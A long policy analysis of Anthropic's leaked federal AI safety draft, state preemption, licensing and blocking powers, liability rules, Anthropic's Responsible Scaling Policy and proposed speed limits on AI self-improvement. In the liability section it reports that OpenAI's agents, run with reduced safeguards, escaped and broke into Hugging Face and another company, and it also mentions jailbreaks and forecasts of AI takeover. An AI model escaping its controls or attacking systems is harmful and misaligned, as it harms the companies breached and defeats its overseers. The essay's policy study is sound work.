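Cimino promised further proposals on several points the critics had raised. The company was considering stricter requirements for incident reports, planned to publish policies on independent evaluators soon, and was still thinking about how to prevent "evaluator shopping". In the coming months it would also explore how the government could adjust the pace of frontier development across the industry. Anthropic had suggested remedies for evaluator shopping in June, but judging by outside readers' descriptions, the draft included none of them.

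### State laws and the move to a floor

Anthropic's June framework accepts a federal override of state laws only if the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" the framework proposes. After the leak, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft bill was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws. He cited internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. He concluded that, by Anthropic's own standard, the bill shouldn't override state laws at all.

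Overriding SB 53 wouldn't by itself contradict Anthropic's support for it. Anthropic worried when it endorsed the law in 2025 that competition would push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. A federal disclosure duty would address that worry in every state. But the override of state audit rules would presumably also have applied to the evaluations in the Massachusetts legislation, which Anthropic had called the country's strongest on AI that summer.

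A more troubling clause appears to stop states from enforcing laws or court decrees that suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, concluded that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict the development of a frontier model. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same complaint. At the time, eight states were suing OpenAI. They asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards were in place, and to forbid models capable of recursive self-improvement until OpenAI could ensure that those models would share human values. If Calvin's reading is right, states could not obtain orders like these on grounds of catastrophic risk, and only Commerce could ask for them.

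Cimino replied that federal law often overrides state law, as it does for nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. He wanted any override of AI safety laws to be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and thought common federal standards made sense for disclosing tests and reporting incidents. The draft would leave states free to protect children and whistleblowers, he wrote, and would preserve state common law on liability. But Hashim quotes him conceding that the wording was "not precise enough". He said the company would clarify that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

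Those two changes would address some of the criticism. A state could require every developer to install a working off switch, but it's unclear from Cimino's promise whether a state court could order a developer to use it.

The FRONTIER Act overrides state rules in the same three areas, disclosure, audits and incident reports. It exempts laws that apply to everyone, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchases of AI. It also lets state attorneys general receive federal reports and sue companies that break the federal rules. This arrangement had some Democratic support in July, when Rep. Obernolte's office quoted Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praising the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to different rules in fifty states. But ARI listed the override among the bill's faults.

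On 19 November, after the Democrats won the House and Senate, Trahan published a clause-by-clause summary of a revised bill that would turn this override into a floor, allowing stricter state laws to stand. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A federal floor makes some conflicts easy to settle. If federal law gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and California gave them 48, California's deadline would stand because it is more protective. It would be harder to settle a conflict in which a state required only one audit a year but held auditors to stricter rules on independence than federal law does. Somebody would have to decide which system protected people better, and Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who that would be. Without an answer, companies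 and states could spend years litigating it.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single set of national AI rules. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging a bill whose rules apply to the few companies that train the largest models.

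Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a federal responsibility, but he opposes a broad override. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him criticizing a three-year override, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The override in the FRONTIER Act's July text has no end date, so his objection applies even more strongly to it.

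### Measured against June, September and the House bill

Anthropic's spokesperson said on the day of the leak that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework. The draft's procedure mostly matched the framework, which had listed a requirement to go to court as one acceptable limit on the agency's power. The draft went beyond the framework on internal use and containment failures.

But Anthropic had presented a range of options in June, and the draft took a narrow one. Under the framework's central option, an agency could have sought a ban on new releases over a violation such as a skipped report. Under the draft, the government could halt a model only over imminent danger. That limit and the self-certified evaluators made the draft weaker than the framework. Bores is therefore right that Anthropic broke its own condition for overriding state laws, and this is the clearest inconsistency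 in the episode.

The draft fell much further short of the September warnings. It proposed periodic evaluations instead of the embedded evaluators Amodei had asked for, and it included no control over the pace of development. Cimino said that ideas such as those in Amodei's essay were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

That is a fair excuse for leaving out a pacing rule, but a poor one for denying Commerce the power to write rules, since an agency with that power can later adopt ideas that nobody has yet worked out how to draft. Anthropic knew this in September 2025, when it asked California to let regulators update SB 53. A year later, with Amodei warning that the technology was moving faster than Congress, Anthropic's draft would have required Congress to pass another law for every important change.

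Compared with the FRONTIER Act, the draft was weaker on evaluators' qualifications, rulemaking, shutdown powers and state authority, and stronger on security, whistleblowers and evaluators' access. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called the draft "astonishingly bad", a judgment that is hard to reconcile with the parts that Hashim and Bullock praised. The fairest criticism is that Obernolte and Trahan wrote their bill before the public knew about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic was circulating a weaker one afterward.

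### What a bargaining draft can show

A draft for negotiation shows what a company would accept and thinks lawmakers might pass, rather than what it would most like. This draft could also influence a real negotiation. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported in September that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill, which her sources thought was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz and Thune are Republicans, and President Trump wanted Congress to override state laws, so a company that wanted a law that year had reason to offer an override. On Amodei's timetable, getting a mediocre law a year earlier could matter a good deal.

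Mowshowitz thought the same timing was the main reason to object. He had warned that the final weeks of the Republican Congress would be the last chance to trade away strong state laws for weak federal ones, and he expected the House, and probably the Senate, to change hands. Both did. Anthropic couldn't have been sure of that in October, but it could see that opposition to AI rules was weakening. Meta had withdrawn $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterm campaigns.

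The need to compromise also doesn't explain every clause. Republicans wanted to override state laws, so that part of the draft shows little about Anthropic's own preferences. But Obernolte, a Republican, had already backed licensed evaluators, broad rulemaking and a shutdown power that didn't need a judge's permission. Other Republicans may have found those clauses unacceptable, and Anthropic may have heard so in private, but its choice of weaker versions was still at least partly its own. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI, concluded that the company was terrified of giving the executive branch a flexible power to make it stop.

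Someone who expected a catastrophe and distrusted this president could reasonably want a judge to approve every shutdown. But that person would also want someone outside the administration, most obviously state courts and attorneys general, to be able to act if the president refused. Critics read the draft as taking that power away from state courts and attorneys general too. Distrust of Trump can't explain that clause. Careless drafting might, since Amodei later blamed careless writing for part of the trouble. A wish to face as few regulators as possible might also explain it.

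Anthropic's descriptions of the draft also changed. On 16 October, its spokesperson told Politico that the draft's proposals were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After the criticism, Cimino described the text as discussion language that Anthropic would revise. On 30 November, Amodei publicly asked for a federal floor and a government power to block unsafe models. Because those requests came after the backlash and the election, they can't show what Anthropic would have settled for in October if the draft hadn't leaked.

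## Who may stop a model and who pays for harm: licensing, blocking powers and liability

Anthropic's leaked draft would have required the government to persuade a judge before it could halt a model. Some critics concluded that the company was simply afraid of being stopped, but a person who fears catastrophe can have other reasons to distrust the strongest legal powers. An official who can shut down a reckless developer can also shut down a careful one and leave the reckless one in the lead. A government that decides which AI models may exist could also use AI to seize lasting power, which is one of Amodei's fears. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei worried that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wanted checks on both.

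### Who has to prove what

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell asked the Senate for licensing that would require developers to get official permission before acting. When Anthropic writes about licenses, it means accreditation for the evaluators who judge developers' models. David Sacks assumes permission in advance when he complains about a "DMV for AI", but the June framework relied on orders after release. People call all three licensing, but they differ in who must prove something and what happens if nobody can.

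| Arrangement | Who has to prove what | If the evidence is unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission before release | The developer proves that the model is safe | The model stays off the market |
| Accreditation of evaluators | The evaluator proves that it is competent and independent | The evaluator can't work, and other rules decide what happens to the model |
| Court order after a finding | The government proves that the model is dangerous | The model stays in use |

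Suppose that evaluators examine ten models. They can show that five are safe and one is dangerous, but they can't tell whether the other four are safe, and one of those four is dangerous. If developers need permission to release a model, all four stay off the market, and the public loses three harmless products. If the government needs a court order to block a model, all four stay in use, including the dangerous one. Because today's tests are immature, the uncertain group could include most models, and the burden of proof would then decide most outcomes.

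Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25 percent would normally want to hold back models whose safety is in doubt. Amodei's 2023 testimony leaned that way, calling for models to pass tests before release. The June 2026 framework and the October draft instead left it to the government to make the case against a model.

His November outline moves part of the burden back to developers, because a company whose model crossed a capability threshold would have to meet an agency's safety requirements. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a commentary hostile to him, the agency could block such a model even if the danger wasn't imminent. Officials would make that decision through a defined administrative process.

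Accreditation matters under any of these arrangements, because officials and judges need competent people to test the models. In June, Anthropic suggested that evaluators disclose their funding and shareholdings, that their staff wait before taking jobs with developers, and that a common industry fund pay for the evaluators' work. It thought a government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself. But an accredited evaluator can't stop a model unless another rule attaches consequences to its findings.

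The institutions needed to license models barely exist, and an agency can't fairly refuse a license for failing a test that nobody has designed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a plan that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's framework. It found that the plan described the override of state laws in far more detail than the methods of measurement, the danger thresholds or the bodies that would do the assessing.

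### Airplanes, drugs and cars

In his June essay, Amodei compares AI models to cars, airplanes and drugs, but American law regulates those three differently. A drug company must prove in trials that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. An aircraft maker must show the FAA that a new design meets published standards. A car maker certifies its own cars, and a federal agency looks for defects afterward. The agency can order a recall and go to court if the maker refuses.

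Amodei named the FAA as his model, but the June framework most resembles the rules for cars, though it is looser in one respect because cars must meet detailed federal standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. That is a little unfair to the June framework, because one of its options would let an agency act if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. But Anthropic didn't define "significant", so two honest agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

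Regulators have good reasons not to copy the FAA's procedure exactly. FAA engineers know most of the ways an airplane can fail, and an approved design changes slowly. AI developers release new models every few months and can't yet demonstrate that any of them is safe. The drug approval procedure would be even harder to copy. Amodei puts the usual regulatory path for a new drug at seven to eight years, which is longer than he expects powerful AI to take to arrive, and he wants regulators to shorten it.

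Aviation also shows why regulators need the power to ground an airplane as well as to approve it in advance. Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf before it entered service in 2017. Two of the airplanes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the model for 20 months.

The June framework has no certificate like aviation's, so the comparison with aviation holds for the kind of agency Amodei wants but not for who has to prove safety. A closer match would require approval only for models above a high threshold of ability, with a decision due within a fixed number of days. His November outline is fairly close to that.

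### The Pentagon ban and the June suspension

Anthropic has more reason than most companies to fear a hostile government. In February 2026 it refused to drop its bans on the military using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

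The Department of Defense relied on procurement laws that let officials exclude a supplier whose products might open government systems to sabotage. Anthropic sued. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel exclusion under a different procurement law. By then the ban was about six weeks old and had no end date. In October, CNA still described Anthropic as a company the administration had banned from the Pentagon.

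Anthropic lost a large customer because of the ban, but it could refuse the Pentagon's terms and keep selling Claude to everyone else. Under a licensing law, the administration might have held up the company's next model for all customers until Anthropic gave in. Anthropic's two limits guard against the drone armies and mass surveillance that Amodei fears, so a licensing power meant to prevent catastrophe could have made those dangers more likely.

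The June suspension was shorter, but it took models away from customers. The Commerce Department issued an order on 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because it feared jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, according to the government, a trusted partner had found one for Fable 5. CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, but complied with the order.

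The order was based on export control law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first major use of those laws directly against AI models instead of chips or other hardware. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company took both models offline for users worldwide.

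On 26 June the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order, 18 days after issuing it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Neither side explained what technical changes had settled the matter.

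The June order may not have been an abuse. The government acted within days on a suspected safety flaw, without waiting for anyone to get hurt, which is what many of Anthropic's critics want from a blocking power. Anthropic also wasn't the only company affected, since the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But that was a request rather than an order, and the public had no standard for judging either. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

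Officials used existing laws in both cases, so a company that persuades Congress not to create a blocking power could still face procurement bans and export orders. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the court review that other agencies' decisions face, which left Anthropic little recourse in June. The fear of abuse is a stronger argument for a law with a fixed procedure than for having no blocking power.

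The leaked draft would have given Anthropic little protection from another order like the one in June. It barred other departments from halting models, but Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said it wouldn't replace export controls. If he was right, the Commerce Department could have issued the same order again without going to court.

### What courts, criteria and boards can fix

Anthropic's June framework includes safeguards against a vindictive agency. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and it couldn't favor or punish a developer for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities and evaluation record. Developers could challenge its decisions through a fast court process.

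These rules would have changed both of Anthropic's cases. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms, which would not have been grounds for an agency to block Claude. The June order is harder to judge because a jailbreak bears on safety. A seven-day limit on temporary orders would have required Commerce to show a judge its evidence by 19 June. Anthropic could have argued that rivals' models with similar weaknesses were still on sale. The judge might still have sided with the government, but the public would have learned more about why.

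An independent board could put some distance between the president and decisions to block a model. Congress has often given regulatory powers to commissions whose members come from both parties and serve fixed terms. This protection looks weaker now, because Trump has dismissed members of several such bodies and defended the dismissals before the Supreme Court. Amodei has suggested using private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects. This would spread the power more widely, though an official who can withdraw an evaluator's authorization would still have some influence over its findings.

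An agency that may act only on listed violations can't easily invent a pretext, but it can't respond to a danger that nobody thought to list. Judicial review has much smaller drawbacks if it comes soon after the order, as Mowshowitz proposed when he criticized the leaked draft.

None of these safeguards helps if the president protects a friendly company by doing nothing, because a judge can overturn an order but usually can't force an unwilling agency to issue one. Private lawsuits can proceed whether or not the president acts.

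### Negligence, strict liability and safe harbors

An article in Lawfare explains that tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on compensation for harm, already applies to frontier developers. Ordinary tort liability mostly rests on negligence, which means an injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Government rules and industry standards can strongly influence what a court considers reasonable, so a published safety plan may help victims show that a company did less than it promised or less than its rivals did.

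Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The rule would help people harmed by AI a lot, because they wouldn't have to prove what reasonable care means in a field without settled standards. Amodei's comparison of future models to weapons-grade nuclear material makes strict liability seem like a natural request.

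A safe harbor works in the other direction, protecting a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. Under a bill proposed by Representative Sam Liccardo of California, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would define the best safety practices for each kind of risk, and a developer whose model met them would not be liable under state law for that risk. He expects competition to push developers to improve, and the center to raise its standards as they do. But a company would have less reason to go beyond the official practices, even if it knew of a danger they missed. His plan also depends on trusting the executive branch, since officials would decide which companies people may sue.

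Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed, Part II* points to precedents for protecting developers. For foundational technologies such as railroads and electric power, America adopted federal standards and removed or severely limited providers' liability for what other people do with their products, though the companies can still be liable for their own misconduct. It would be odd to sue a power company because a burglar used an electric drill, but a model that guides a user through making a pathogen contributes much more to the crime.

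Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI backed in 2026, offered developers a much broader shield. A developer that had published safety and transparency reports would not be liable for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion in property damage, unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was merely careless could therefore have to pay for a smaller accident but not for a disaster of that size.

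Anthropic lobbied against the bill, arguing that a transparency law should hold companies accountable rather than exempt them from responsibility. This fits its warnings well, because the bill would have removed liability for the kind of disaster Amodei fears in return for reports whose contents companies controlled. Anthropic gave up the chance of that protection for itself by opposing the bill, although a company with a reputation for caution might expect lawsuits to hurt its rivals more.

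In November, Amodei restated the position in his five-principles essay. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that companies should be responsible for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he added. He was rejecting safe harbors, but he was asking for ordinary negligence rules, not strict liability.

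Anthropic's distrust of the executive doesn't explain that choice, because victims bring strict liability cases and courts decide them, which gives the president no new power. A better explanation is that strict liability would make developers pay for harms they couldn't reasonably have prevented, including some crimes by their customers. That could be unfair to a careful company, but a person who thought AI might kill millions would have a reason to accept that. Others in Washington were moving toward stricter rules. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat had floated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

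### Harm that no company could pay for

The threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only up to the amount it can lose. If a precaution lowers the chance of a disaster by Δ*p*, the disaster would do harm *H*, and the company is worth *W*, then

Value of the precaution to the public = Δ*p* × *H*

Value of the precaution to the company, from liability alone = Δ*p* × (the smaller of *H* and *W*)

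For the plague that does $100 trillion of damage, a precaution that lowers its probability by 1 in 1,000 is worth $100 billion to the public. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares, so avoiding liability would justify spending at most $1.5 billion on the precaution. For a developer worth $1 billion, the limit is $1 million. Liability therefore does least to restrain small or nearly bankrupt companies, which may have the strongest reasons to gamble.

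Strict liability wouldn't change this much. If victims could prove negligence half the time, Anthropic's incentive would be $750 million under negligence rules and $1.5 billion under strict liability, both tiny beside $100 billion. For an accident that did $10 billion of damage, which Anthropic could pay in full, strict liability would close the gap. So Amodei's preference for negligence matters for large accidents, but hardly matters for the worst catastrophes he warns about.

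Compulsory insurance would help with the middle range too, but no insurer could cover a loss close to a year's output of the world economy. The United States met a similar problem with nuclear power. Reactor operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle any losses beyond that. The country also requires operators to hold a federal license, rather than relying on liability to keep reactors safe.

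Another approach is to make companies pay more for near misses. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to reflect the far larger harm that the developer risked. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so ordinary compensation would barely affect OpenAI. But if a court found that the same conduct had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $300 billion in damage, it could add $300 million to the award. Such a probability would be hard to prove, since even the companies can't estimate it well.

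Criminal law could also reach cases in which the damages are small. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) argues for a new corporate offense covering preventable harm by AI agents. He notes that OpenAI was running its agents with reduced safeguards when they escaped, and that they broke into at least one company besides Hugging Face. A conviction could damage a company's reputation and contracts more than a modest damages award would, but a company can't pay more than it owns, whether in fines or damages.

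In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic preferred deterrence to most early enforcement. By November 2026, Amodei disagreed with people who think liability alone can ensure safety, and wanted regulation as well. Mowshowitz also thinks liability alone is not enough, because "the incentives do not line up".

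## Whether to pause: Anthropic's own commitment and its call to slow down

A company whose leaders fear a catastrophe can stop building without waiting for a law, and in September 2023 Anthropic promised to do so under certain conditions. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities were, and listed the safeguards each level needed. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to train stronger models outpaced its ability to safeguard them.

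The promise applied regardless of what rivals did, except in an emergency where a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was close to causing a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it.

### How the promise changed

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. It wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Under version 3.0 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model only for as long as it believes it has "a significant lead" over its competitors. The new version also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are in the second category.

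Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision, defended it in public. He has promoted policies of this kind since 2023 and is married to Daniela Amodei. He argued that some of the higher safety levels required things no company could achieve alone, such as protecting a model from theft by a determined foreign government. Anthropic would then have had to stop while less careful companies carried on, and he doubted that this would make anyone safer. He also thought that a rigid promise distorts judgment, because if a finding of danger would shut down the company's research, its staff will be tempted to conclude that the model falls just below the threshold or that a weak safeguard is good enough.

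Critics answered that a promise to stop matters only when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023, so it could not justify breaking its promise by citing unforeseen competition. People had also relied on the promise. In 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger published a defense of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) titled *RSPs are pauses done right*.

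Karnofsky is right that a company judging itself will be tempted to cheat, but outside judges would address that problem without removing the promise. His point about competitors is harder to answer. One developer's pause might gain the world very little time, and a company that foresees this may be wiser to admit it than to leave in place a promise it expects to break.

The weakness of the new wording is that Anthropic decides whether it has a significant lead. Amodei wrote in November that American labs are usually only a few months apart, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI"). If a few months doesn't count as significant, the promise will almost never apply. But the company has sometimes delayed a product when it was ahead, as with its Mythos-class models in early 2026.

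### The call to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested that companies might have to slow development because AI would soon be able to build its own successors (Moon 2026, *Anthropic proposes a global slowdown of AI development*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by Tech Trenches, says the company offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept".

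Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. It argues for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI's abilities enough for safety work to keep up, without halting it. Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying them to learn how to control powerful AI was, he wrote, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong, so researchers could now make good use of extra time.

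He proposed three steps, which governments and companies could take in any order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders the same kind of continuous access that its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some useful agreements would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to hold back products.
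- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and without conditions, but the coordination in its plan needs other parties. So the step it took alone would let outsiders see how fast it was going, but didn't require it to slow down.

The evaluator METR, which began its assessment in October, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Diario TI adds that Anthropic kept much of the evidence out of the published report for commercial reasons. Mowshowitz praised the commitment to embedded evaluators, which OpenAI later matched, but thought that neither company was giving them the full access an employee has, because both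 had trade secrets to protect.

Some forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's report. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made 2027 his baseline for an explosive acceleration. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz also thought the danger in 2027 was real, but he found many of these revisions too large.

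### A wait of 60 to 90 days

On 30 November Amodei proposed a legal speed limit. He did not object to AI developers using AI to write code and make their chips more efficient, which he said they had done for years. He wanted a rule that drew a line somewhere between those uses and full recursive self-improvement.

The rule he thought promising would bar a company from using a frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones to improve future frontier models for 60 to 90 days after it finishes training the model. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. The company could still use the model for safety research, and researchers would have time to study the model before it is used to improve the next one.

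How much a wait slows progress depends on the model, because the company can keep working with the old one in the meantime. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one does, then

Research time lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1/*r*)

where the lost time is measured in days of research at the new model's speed.

| How much faster research would go with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
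| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 times | about 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | about 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule would therefore delay research very little if a new model were only a modest improvement, but by nearly the full waiting period if the model were about to transform research. That suits a rule meant to prevent a runaway process. The rule would also limit the number of model generations that could each build the next to between four and six a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26 a year, which is too many for the limit to matter.

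The calculation also shows that the slowdown would probably be smaller than it sounds. METR's doubling is relative to research without AI, so the gain from one model to the next is presumably less than double.

Amodei's other speed proposal would limit how much more capable each new model may be, which a waiting period doesn't do. A qualified agency, such as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set capability thresholds and could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei preferred this to a cap on the computing power companies may use. A cap would be easier to check, since officials can count chips, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power.

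These thresholds closely resemble the RSP of 2023. Anthropic had promised to stop if its models outran its safeguards, dropped that promise in February 2026, and in November asked Congress to impose much the same rule on everyone. The sequence fits Karnofsky's explanation that Anthropic objected to being bound alone. But the RSP named specific abilities and safeguards, while Amodei proposed no values for the new thresholds. Before the November essay came out, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing meant. A waiting period measured in days partly answers that complaint, but the thresholds still need numbers.

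### A wait of 14 days

Anthropic's own version of the speed limit lasts only 14 days. During that time, the company may use a new model for security and safety work if it has judged the model safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) ("Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next AI model by six weeks or more"). Amodei called the rule an experiment that Anthropic might extend, and admitted that it fell far short of what he wanted the law to require.

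He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research projects continued. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

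The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month. It kept releasing products on schedule, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement in a filing carries legal risk. Its stronger objection is to the 14-day rule, because Anthropic itself decides whether a project counts as safety work or capabilities work.

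Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's policy work in the Asia-Pacific region, conceded that a speed limit needs some means of verification. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that he wants the limit to prevent models from training their successors with no human oversight, a prospect he called "extremely dangerous". He thought this could happen as early as next year without intervention. He said Claude led about 3 percent of the work of building a new model in March and 26 percent in August.

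The voluntary steps are small compared with that forecast. Six weeks is shorter than the wait Amodei would impose by law after every major model. Transferring more than 100 people may be the more serious sacrifice, because they would otherwise have been making Claude more capable.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies accepted internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on the subject. NDTV Profit quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

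Amodei welcomed the accord for advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is decent evidence that rival companies will agree to some inspection, even under a president who had just vowed never to "stifle" AI. But none of the signatories agreed to slow any training. By early December OpenAI had classed a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as high-risk for its ability to improve AI systems, according to Diario TI.

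OpenAI published its own plan for limiting superintelligence within hours of Amodei's November essay. The plan relies on standards agreed between companies and gives the government no particular role. Amodei rejects that approach because one company that ignored the standards could put everyone in danger.

The record so far supports him. Companies have accepted auditors, reports and short delays, but each still decides for itself how fast to go. The law he proposes would be largely unnecessary if voluntary restraint were enough.

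### China

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely.

The worry about authoritarian states is mostly about China. If American companies stopped while Chinese ones continued, the leading AI might end up under a government that Amodei expects to use it for repression. This is a serious objection to the Sanders and Casar bill, because a permanent ban in the United States alone would give Chinese developers unlimited time to catch up. Casar answered the November essay the same night by repeating that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Supporters of the bill could add that an AI nobody can control would be no use to Beijing either. That is a good reply if the AI is uncontrollable,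 but a Chinese system that its makers could control would still be dangerous.

The objection about China is much weaker against an international halt, because China would be part of it. Mowshowitz noticed that Amodei seems to have in mind a pause by America, or by Anthropic, that China doesn't join. He also thinks Amodei underestimates America's lead, and that Chinese companies would have more trouble advancing the frontier alone than they have had following it.

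Amodei's own proposal would also reduce the American lead over China. He estimates that American models are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If six more generations are coming and each doubles the speed of research, waits of 60 to 90 days would set American companies back about six to nine months. He thinks the country can absorb this delay if it also tightens chip export controls and limits China's remote access to data centers. A single six-month pause would cause about the same delay, so anyone who accepts the delay from his proposal can't reject a short pause only because of China.

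### Verification

An international halt needs a way to detect cheating, and Amodei's September plan treats verification as the main difficulty in dealing with authoritarian governments. *AI breakout time* (2026) borrows a solution from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to react if it broke the rules. Governments could similarly cap AI capability and limit each country's chips so that secretly exceeding the cap would take longer than inspectors need to detect the attempt.

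Suppose, for illustration, that the forbidden model takes 10²⁸ operations to train and each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, so inspectors could miss it for two years and still find it before training finished. A million chips would finish in about four months, but they are hard to hide because they need roughly as much electricity as a large city.

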